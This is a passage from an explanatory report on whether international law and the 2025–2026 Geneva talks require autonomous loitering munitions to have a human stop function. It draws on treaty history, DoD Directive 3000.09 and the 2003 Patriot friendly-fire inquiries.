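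Within an army, the duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, but the duty to cancel has no named addressee. Switzerland once confined all these precautions to commanders at battalion level or above, then withdrew that reservation in 2005. Britain limits the duty to cancel to people who have "the authority and the practical possibility" to do so. Sassòli and Quintin accept the limit of practical possibility as obvious. They reject the limit of authority, because anyone who knows that an attack is unlawful and can stop it must do so, whatever their rank. (A later section deals with who may give the order, and with the liability of commanders.)

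### Does a duty to cancel require a weapon that can be cancelled?

Article 57 does not expressly require a stop function, but Brehm (2019) argues in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British organisation Article 36, that an attacker "must be in a position" to assess the expected harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. On this view, a force that launches a weapon it cannot stop has made itself unable to carry out one of its legal duties.

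The ICRC gives the fullest version of the argument, which depends on when an attack begins. Lawyers disagree about this. If the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, the duty to cancel covers little more than the weapon's dive at the target. The ICRC argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal assessment. The duty to cancel then lasts for the whole flight. To carry it out, the user must be able to watch events and intervene in time, so the ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" to allow this. Weapons that do not allow it must have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them.

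Artillery is a difficulty for this argument, because no crew can call back a shell, yet armies do not regard shells as unlawful for that reason. Some missiles fly for much longer, such as a class of Tomahawk cruise missile, cited by Sassòli and Quintin, that may take about 100 minutes to reach its target. They conclude that whether the duty to cancel applies should depend on whether the missile's design allows its crew to abort or divert it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that for most of history people have accepted harm caused by a change in circumstances after the shot as terrible but not immoral, provided those who fired did their best with what they knew.

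In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020), an American law professor, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that future weapons may perform it as well as people or better. If so, software that broke off the dive on its own could satisfy the duty. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, considers the concerns about precautions valid but expects the use of autonomous weapons to be lawful in many circumstances.

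Software can call off some attacks, as in the patent for a drone that breaks off when its camera picture changes too much. But, like Musandu's coded switch, it may repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Sassòli and Quintin also point out that the signs that convince a person to break off an attack are hard to turn into code, and that the enemy can fake them. For example, if the software spares anything carrying ladders, the enemy could put ladders on rocket launchers.

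On the text alone, Jensen and other defenders of autonomous weapons have the stronger argument about whether there is a general requirement for a recall function. The duty depends on someone becoming aware and being able to act, and states have used weapons without a recall function for as long as the duty has existed. The ICRC makes some allowance for this in its proposed rules for a new treaty, where it asks for human supervision and intervention "to the maximum extent feasible", with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback. It also acknowledges that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law.

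The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene, and that armed forces use most of these weapons where there are no civilians. This practice shows that a stop function is often practicable, but it doesn't establish a customary rule, which would require evidence that armed forces provide the function because they believe the law requires it.

Shells are a weaker precedent than they seem, because an attacker must also take all feasible precautions in choosing a weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, call this requirement the key to the controversy. They argue that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. The ICRC reaches much the same conclusion and adds that an attacker choosing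 between two autonomous weapons may have to use the one that can be deactivated quickly. An artillery crew with no other weapon available may fire a shell that cannot be recalled, but an army with two equally effective munitions would find it much harder to justify launching the one that doesn't accept a stop command over a city.

### An hour over the city

Suppose an army sends a munition over a city to search for rocket launchers for an hour. A shell might be in the air for 30 seconds. If something that matters legally, such as a bus stopping or a school letting out, happens near a possible target once every 20 minutes on average, the chance of this happening is about 2.5 per cent during the shell's flight and about 95 per cent during the munition's search. The rate is invented, but at any plausible rate an assessment made at launch is far more likely to be out of date for the munition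 than for the shell.

Planners can study a Tomahawk's target beforehand and know where it will be, even if the missile flies for 100 minutes. When they launch a searching munition, they do not know what it will hit or where, so the two weapons differ in more than flight time. The ICRC therefore requires the user to assess every strike the munition might make throughout its area and period of operation, allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee. In a city, that may be impossible unless the user very tightly limits the area, the time and the kinds of target.

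Defenders of such weapons can fairly answer that, unlike a shell, the munition scans again before it dives. How much this helps depends on the target. The Israeli Harpy NG, Jensen's example, can loiter for up to nine hours, but it attacks radars, whose military status doesn't change. The ICRC considers such targets much safer to leave to a machine. In its opposite example, a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over might strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians, and the plumber's van presents the same kind of risk.

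In such a case, the launch itself may be unlawful. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to launch a weapon against military vehicles if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise argue that operators are responsible for using a weapon that is too imprecise for a city if they could reasonably foresee excessive harm. A stop button does not solve this problem, because many dives are too short for a commander to rely on an operator to stop attacks on vans that the software has misidentified.

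If the force cannot stop the munition, more of the burden falls on the planners. Sassòli and Quintin propose as a general rule that the less those carrying out an attack can verify, the more those planning it must. For an hour-long search without a radio link, the planners would have to do before launch nearly all the checking that a crew would otherwise do during the flight. They might manage this for a list of known launcher sites in an evacuated district, but could hardly do it for a busy neighbourhood on a weekday morning.

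### Treaties that wrote a stop into the weapon

States have sometimes required weapons to become harmless by design, first in the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines. It prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they have missed their target. A similar rule for loitering munitions would prevent one that had missed its target from exploding when it hit something else.

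Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1996 text on mines and booby traps, limits how many anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may stay live. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 1,000 such mines land in a district, up to 100 may still be live after 30 days and one after 120. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol sets no percentages and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible".

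The ICRC applies the wording on anti-vehicle mines almost unchanged to autonomous weapons that a user cannot stop, but omits the phrase about feasibility. This makes sense because a mine also strikes whatever triggers it, without a person choosing the target. Most states later decided that time limits on anti-personnel mines did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban the mines.

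The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 comes closer to a weapon that hunts for targets. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, called submunitions, and the convention bans them. A weapon falls outside the ban if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
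- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

A submunition of this kind uses its own sensors to find and attack a tank, and nobody has to be able to call off the attack. The general law of war still governs the weapon's use.

Every one of these mechanisms is a form of self-neutralisation. None would save the van, because they all act after a miss, a loss of control or a period of time. They lend some support to Jensen's side of the argument, because where states wanted a weapon to stop, they wrote the requirement down, and even then they did not insist on a human command. But the treaties deal with weapons that sit in the ground, drift or fall within moments, for which a radio link would have made little sense. They are less relevant to an aircraft that circles for an hour and may already carry a radio. They do show that states can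 agree on technical standards for making a weapon harmless, including a permitted failure rate.

### What counts as a populated place

No single legal definition of a populated area covers all weapons. The most detailed definition is in the 1980 Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers incendiary weapons. Its term "concentration of civilians" includes both permanent and temporary concentrations, such as inhabited parts of cities, towns and villages, camps and columns of refugees, and groups of nomads. The Explosive Weapons Monitor's definition, given earlier, uses the same language. The Protocol forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on any military objective inside such a concentration. A loitering munition that mainly used fire to do its damage would come under that ban even if it had a stop button.

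A column of refugees counts as a populated place, so a populated place can move. If planners draw a no-strike boundary around a city before launch, several thousand people may be walking along a road outside that boundary two hours later. Changing the boundary during the flight requires a communications link to the munition.

Additional Protocol I forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as one target. For example, an army may not bombard a whole neighbourhood because it contains three launchers. A munition that finds and strikes each launcher separately does not necessarily break this rule, and may be a way to comply with it. But a commander cannot justify every strike in the search area by the military value of clearing the whole district. The ICRC accepts adding up the military advantage of several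 strikes only when they belong to one finite operation, such as an attack on the linked radars of an air-defence system.

Defenders must also avoid, to the maximum extent feasible, placing military objectives in or near "densely populated areas", which the Protocol does not define. A force that parks its launcher beside a block of flats may be breaking this rule, but a breach does not release the attacker from the duty to cancel an attack.

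Amended Protocol II is one case in which states allowed human supervision to make a weapon acceptable in a town. It restricts booby traps in cities, towns and villages where ground forces are not fighting or about to fight. Soldiers may use the traps there only if they place them on or close to a military objective, or if they take measures to protect civilians, such as posting sentries, who cannot stop an explosion but can warn people away.

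More than 80 states endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas in Dublin in November 2022. They promised to restrict or refrain from using such weapons there, as appropriate, when civilian harm is to be expected, and to take into account foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing its water supply. The United States and Britain endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. The declaration is not legally binding, does not define a populated area and does not call for any weapon to have an override. A government that endorsed it would still find it awkward to explain why its army had sent a munition over a city with no way to stop it, when the army had munitions that could be stopped.

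### When existing law requires an override

Anyone who has a working stop function and realises that the attack is unlawful must use it, whether or not their state is party to the Protocol. An army that has weapons both with and without a stop function must choose one with it if the stop would reduce civilian harm and the choice would sacrifice nothing of military importance. The same reasoning should apply to settings, so a crew that can choose what its munition does when it loses contact would need a military reason to select "continue" over a city.

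The law does not require an override for a shell fired at a target the crew has just checked, or for a munition that attacks warships in waters without civilian traffic. It also does not clearly require one when a force has only weapons that cannot be stopped after launch, as long as the commander can foresee every strike well enough to judge it lawful before launch. Few commanders could do so over a busy city, and one who cannot must not launch, even if the weapon has an override. If the Zaporizhzhia drone had no antennas for remote control, as the reports on similar wrecks suggest, the legal case against its operators would depend on what they knew and decided before they gave up control.

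Lawyers still disagree about whether the law requires a stop function that has military disadvantages. A radio link for stopping the weapon can reveal the crew's position, fail under jamming or make a munition more expensive. Schmitt and Thurnher would weigh these drawbacks as a reasonable attacker would, which could often justify using a weapon without a link. The ICRC gives the drawbacks less weight where civilians are present, and would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians.

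The comparison between weapons also covers only those a force has available. States must review new weapons for legality before adopting them, but a reviewer can approve a munition that has no stop function because it has lawful uses at sea or in open desert. If a state buys only such munitions, its commanders will have no stoppable one to choose. The ICRC wants a new treaty to fill this gap, and in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it urged governments to start negotiating from the draft text they had discussed since 2024.

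## What rules written for autonomous weapons say about deactivation

The general law of war does not clearly require armies to build a stop function into their weapons. Governments have tried to fill this gap with rules for autonomous weapons, some by setting policies for their own forces and others by making political promises with groups of allies. In Geneva, 128 states have worked on a common text, but by late November 2026 they had not agreed on a binding rule.

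### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Both versions require a weapon's controls to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A crew with a munition over a city should therefore know how to switch off its targeting software. But the directive sets no time limit for the procedure to take effect and does not clearly require it to work after launch.

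Both versions also require a weapon to stop or seek further human input if it cannot complete its engagements within set limits. In 2012 the Pentagon limited the time to what the commander and operator intended. The 2023 version added a geographic area and other operational limits. Suppose the crew lets the munition search one district for launchers for an hour. If the munition is pursuing a launcher that drives out of the district, it must end the pursuit or request the crew's approval to continue. If it has lost its link to the crew, it cannot request approval and must end the pursuit.

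This rule applies only to weapons that have passed their time limit or left their assigned area. It would not protect the people in the plumber's van, because a munition that mistakes the van for its target and dives on it in the tenth minute, inside the district, is within both limits.

The Pentagon's directive comes closest to requiring an override in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Operators must be able to end an engagement before such a weapon does unacceptable damage, even if it malfunctions. But the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons are exempt when they defend places such as bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. A munition that searches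 a city for launchers would need approval whether or not it had an override. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval requirement when a military need is urgent.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many news reports say it does. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgement need not involve manual control of the weapon and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who picks the district, the hour and the type of target before launch may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody can communicate with the munition afterwards.

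In 2026, Tan opposed an overhaul of the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since amended the text.

### Promises among allies, and China's definition

The 2023 directive also requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO adopted nearly the same idea, which it called "governability", in its 2021 AI strategy. Its members committed to using AI in ways that let them detect unintended consequences and take steps, such as deactivation, when a system does not behave as intended.

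In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The February version called on states to design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate it. The version that states endorsed from November onwards calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and gives deactivation as an example, so a state could follow it by using a different safeguard. Neither the declaration nor the NATO principle is legally binding.

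All three texts tie deactivation to unintended behaviour, which covers fewer cases than it seems to. It includes a munition diving on a plumber's van. But if the munition has found a real launcher and a bus pulls up beside the launcher, the software is still working as intended, though the crew may have a legal duty to cancel the attack. A system built only to detect unintended behaviour and shut down the software would not help them.

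China made the lack of a stop function part of its definition of the autonomous weapons it wanted to prohibit. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks listed five features of these weapons: lethality, full autonomy without any human intervention, the impossibility of terminating them once they have started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn and expand their functions beyond human expectations. In 2022 China added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time.

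On paper, China's phrase "at any time" is stricter than the American or NATO wording. China's prohibition is much weaker, because a weapon apparently needs all five features to be banned. A munition that nobody can stop would not be banned if its software did not change between flights, which may well be true of the image-recognition software in a loitering munition. Such a munition would not count as acceptable either, so the weapons that matter most here fall into neither category.

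### Two words in the December 2025 text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the result would become a treaty. As the talks went on, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text.

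The *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Item D is to ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The words "and/or" let a state satisfy the clause by fielding a weapon that its crew can deactivate, one that makes itself harmless, or one with both features. The second option permits a weapon that no person can stop. For example, a munition with no radio receiver and a thirty-minute timer would meet the clause, even though the timer could not save the van.

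The phrase "in a timely manner" applies only to deactivation, so the clause sets no deadline for the automatic mechanism. Read literally, it would allow a munition to lie armed in a stairwell for a month until its battery dies.

Automatic mechanisms are worth mentioning because they work even when no command can get through. But the ICRC proposes them only as a fallback, while "and/or" makes them an equal alternative to a human stop. If the drafters had written "and", a weapon would have needed both a human stop and an automatic one, which would have ruled out many munitions without a reliable link.

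The clause also covers only deactivation, not aborts. It sets no rule for where a stopped weapon comes down, so a munition that can only cut its motor would comply, even if it did so over a market street.

Item E of the same list would limit the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The perimeter helps keep a munition out of the next town, but it may itself contain a city. The limit to military objects does not protect the van, because the munition's software has classified the van as military. A person who could stop the weapon could still protect the van.

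### What changed by September 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the later versions as a rolling text of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of speech-recognition transcripts, the chair explained that the July draft simply incorporated the June text, so the deactivation clause did not change between them. On 11 August he circulated further suggestions, which the delegates debated in the first days of the final session.

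The clause was still in the draft when that session began. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the draft's measures and urged states to keep it. The same day, according to the United Nations transcript, the United Arab Emirates supported wording under which a weapon could be deactivated or neutralised in a timely manner, calling this an important operational guarantee if a weapon departs from its task or from the law.

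Item E seems to have been dropped by then. Delegates went through a list of four items. Deactivation was again item D, and there was no separate rule on perimeters or military objects. Item B still mentioned limits on types of target, duration and geographical scope. The ICRC asked the group to restore a stricter limit from an earlier version, which would have allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. A rocket launcher is military by nature, but a van becomes a military objective only through how someone uses it. Under the stricter rule, an army could not have set its munition to look for vans, although the software could still have mistaken a van for a launcher.

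### The fight over a human who can intervene

On 1 September, the United States proposed replacing the deactivation clause. It objected to the word "timely" because, in its view, the law of war sets no abstract time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It instead proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. The United States modelled this on the 1996 rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which has the same feasibility qualification.

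This wording alone would not help during the dive, because the munition is still searching for launchers and its military purpose has not ended. But the American delegation proposed a second clause, again subject to feasibility, on measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. Without the feasibility qualification, this would have been better than the December clause, because it covers aborting an attack as well as deactivation, and separates stopping an attack from making a leftover weapon harmless.

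The United States named three measures that it considers always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and limits on civilian harm. It did not include intervention or neutralisation, which it said are sometimes not feasible. That is true of a shell in flight or a weapon under heavy jamming. But a government may also call a radio link infeasible because it considers the link too expensive or thinks it would give away the crew's position.

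China proposed that developers build in appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", which leaves developers to decide whether a weapon needs them. It pointed out that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when they lose contact. The proposal is much weaker than China's own 2022 standard, under which a weapon is acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time.

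Israel objected to treating any of the listed measures as requirements and wanted the text to present them as practical tools that states can use "where appropriate". It also opposed the phrase "human judgment and control", because readers might take it to mean continuous human control of a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through the design of the weapon, the limits they set and the decision to activate it. By that standard, an army that tested its munition well and chose the district carefully could claim to have exercised human control even if it had no way to call off the munition's dive.

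Ireland proposed the strongest alternative, which would require people to keep the capacity to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered that this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and leave no time for meaningful intervention. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which a person cannot abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software still can.

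Finland is right that any stop command comes too late in the last moments of a flight. But the munition may have circled for most of an hour before that, and a person with a working link could have recalled it during nearly all of that time. The limit at the end is a poor reason to have no way of stopping the weapon earlier. Onboard software can't fully replace that person, because it may repeat its own mistake.

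Norway responded to the objection by explaining that the wording did not demand constant control. It meant that if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a particular point, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. Norway wanted the text to mention reassessment when circumstances change, because it thought a decision made before activation would not always be enough. On this reading, an air-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles might need little intervention, while a munition circling over a shopping street for an hour would need a great deal.

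Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the text requires only care, a commander who planned diligently has met the requirement, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. Pakistan also opposed letting states pick the measures that suited them.

These proposals would treat the same munition very differently. Suppose it has no receiver, only a timer that makes it harmless after thirty minutes.

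| Wording | What it asks for | Would the munition comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism | Yes |
| China, September 2026 | Appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed" | Yes, if its developer sees no need for more |
| United States, September 2026 | Where feasible, ways to cancel an attack, and to neutralise a weapon that no longer serves its purpose | Yes, if a command link is not feasible |
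| Norway, September 2026 | People keep the capacity to act on their judgement, including when circumstances change | Probably not over a busy city |

Norway's wording would protect the van's occupants best, provided the link worked and somebody noticed the mistake. Australia said it could not support a text that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC disagreed, arguing that the measures were already a minimum, since they set no particular size for the area or length for the mission, and that making them optional would leave them meaningless.

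### Safeguards that states removed

On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph from the draft. Under its December version, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for a minimum for training and countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. According to the afternoon transcript, so did New Zealand and the Philippines, and Cuba said that most of the room had supported the paragraph.

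The deletion probably matters less for overrides than for the arms trade. A munition without a stop function may be lawful against ships on the open sea, so the deleted paragraph would not have prevented an army from buying one and later flying it over a city. The paragraph might, however, have stopped a state from exporting a weapon too unpredictable to be lawful anywhere.

In his August suggestions, the chair had also dropped a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. He thought the broader term "scale of operation" covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back, while Denmark welcomed its removal. The limit makes little difference for a loitering munition that destroys itself in its only attack, but it would matter for a drone that carries six small bombs. If the drone had to obtain new authorisation after each strike, a first mistake would not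 lead to a second, even if the communications link broke, because the drone would stop attacking.

During the session, the draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, Russia objected that nobody had made clear what these concepts meant or how to apply them. Pakistan replied that people cannot judge a weapon's effects in advance unless it is predictable, and cannot establish who was responsible for a bad strike unless they can trace and explain what it did. On 3 September, Chile complained that the draft no longer gave explainability the same standing as the other three requirements.

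The loss could hinder an investigation into a weapon's failure to stop on command. A traceable munition might have a log showing that the command arrived and that the software did not act on it. Without an explanation of why, the manufacturer may not know what to repair in the remaining 199 weapons of the same type.

Russia also wanted to delete a paragraph requiring states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, calling it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. Pakistan answered that the word "internal" left each state free to choose its own procedure, and that customary law already requires investigations of credible allegations of serious violations. The chair kept the paragraph in the 3 September draft but shortened it to what he called its essence.

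The United States framed its objections as legal corrections, arguing that several paragraphs misstated the law of war or went beyond the convention. For example, it opposed a separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, saying that existing prohibitions already cover them. Some of these corrections were sound. But the separate prohibition would have made it easier to challenge the use of a munition that searches over a city for an hour and that nobody can stop, because its users could hardly foresee every object it might strike.

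### The final report

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition the states agreed on. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without a human operator intervening.

The United Nations transcript of that day records that, shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that a weapon is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A munition with a stop button therefore still counts as autonomous if it can find and attack a target by itself. The definition appears to exclude a weapon sent against a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation. A munition sent to destroy three launchers in a known yard might then fall outside the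 text and all its safeguards, even though the plumber could drive into the yard while the munition is on its way.

What happened to the deactivation clause is less clear. When the chair presented his draft on 3 September, he listed its main changes and did not mention deactivation, which is weak evidence that the clause was still in the text. That afternoon, however, India said the list of measures needed more discussion, and further talks followed in the evening.

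States must have deleted or merged some paragraphs of the 3 September draft by the next day. That draft had the rule on changes to a weapon's mission at item D of paragraph 37, but Türkiye, in a statement shortly before adoption, cited it as item D of paragraph 36. Türkiye also referred to the report's recommendations as paragraph 46, although the draft had substantive paragraphs up to at least 47. The list of measures survived in some form, and a deactivation clause would most naturally have followed the mission rule as item E.

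Statements made around the adoption do not settle whether the adopted text included item E. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair's summary for the states preparing the next conference, which refers to measures for exercising control and human judgement without naming them. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but it did not identify them. These statements therefore do not prove that 128 states agreed on a deactivation clause, or that they rejected one.

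The report does not oblige anyone to build a stop function. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It said that paragraphs using the word "must" reflected only duties each state already had, and that they did not show what customary law requires. The second point matters for Türkiye because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty.

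Austria, by contrast, wanted states to start negotiating a protocol from the result immediately, even though it fell well below Austria's expectations, because it thought another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiations. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons.

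### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's parties met for a review conference in Geneva from 16 November. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides by consensus, so one opponent was enough to prevent a mandate for a treaty.

The talks ran through the last night and ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes the outcome as a much weaker mandate, which asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on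 a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Guardian attributed the failure to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russian and American opposition.

The mandate advances the talks because states have now agreed to draft an instrument, whereas the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of one. An agreed instrument could be useful even if it is not binding. Armies could copy a good technical standard for stop functions into their purchasing contracts, and a government that had accepted the standard would have to explain any munitions that did not meet it.

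The decision, however, commits states only to a procedure. It does not regulate any weapon, so the law is unchanged for a crew with a munition in the air. If the new talks produce a treaty, it will bind only the states that join it. Until then, a government that wants munitions without a stop function has to satisfy only the general law of war and its own policy. Because the new talks also proceed by consensus, any of the 128 parties can block a duty to keep a human able to stop the weapon, or insist on adding "and/or", "as needed" or "to the extent feasible" to it.

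## What investigated accidents show about stopping a weapon in time

The Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, had a stop function long before diplomats in Geneva debated requiring one. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The inquiries that followed explain in unusual detail how operators can have a working stop function and not use it.

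### The Tornado

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its software classifies it as an aircraft or as one of several kinds of missile. An operator must then authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but not in automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and the software is more likely to misclassify objects. The Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for a person to control each step.

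Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings. The descent matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, a transponder that answers automatically if the aircraft is friendly, and got no reply. They launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

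The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the aircraft as friendly. It also found the software's criteria much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

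According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because the operator in the earlier van example needed 17 seconds to notice the mistake and decide. That is well within the board's figure but longer than Hawley's.

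Even a full minute would have helped only if the crew had waited, because everything on their screen indicated a missile. The board found that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits to see whether an anti-radiation missile is real may be killed by it, and the Army had trained this crew to fire early.

### The order that fired a missile

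After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had batteries switch their launchers to standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again.

Then radar interference produced a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

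The commanders had meant standby as a safeguard, but taking the launcher out of standby caused it to fire. A safer design would have required separate commands to ready the launcher and to fire it. A loitering munition could have the same flaw. If a crew pauses the munition's targeting software over a crowded street and later resumes it to get an updated picture, the munition might dive on a target it had already selected.

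The crew could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, because it judged that there was enough evidence at the time to justify an abort. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. As far as they could tell, they were shooting at a missile. Hawley's argument is stronger, since evidence in the system is of little use to an officer who has not noticed it. The board's view would be stronger if the director had seen a clear sign of the error and done nothing.

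### Trained to trust the system

Hawley recounts that tests before the accidents had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the people who trained the crews did not hear about it. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Its own board criticised training built on "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

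According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied.

Hawley blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking (the next section covers the laboratory evidence). This explains the general pattern better than it explains the Tornado shootdown. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. A sceptical, well-trained crew that saw the same symbol and got no transponder signal might also have fired. Hawley also had some stake in his explanation,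 because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but a separate panel of Pentagon advisers reached much the same conclusion.

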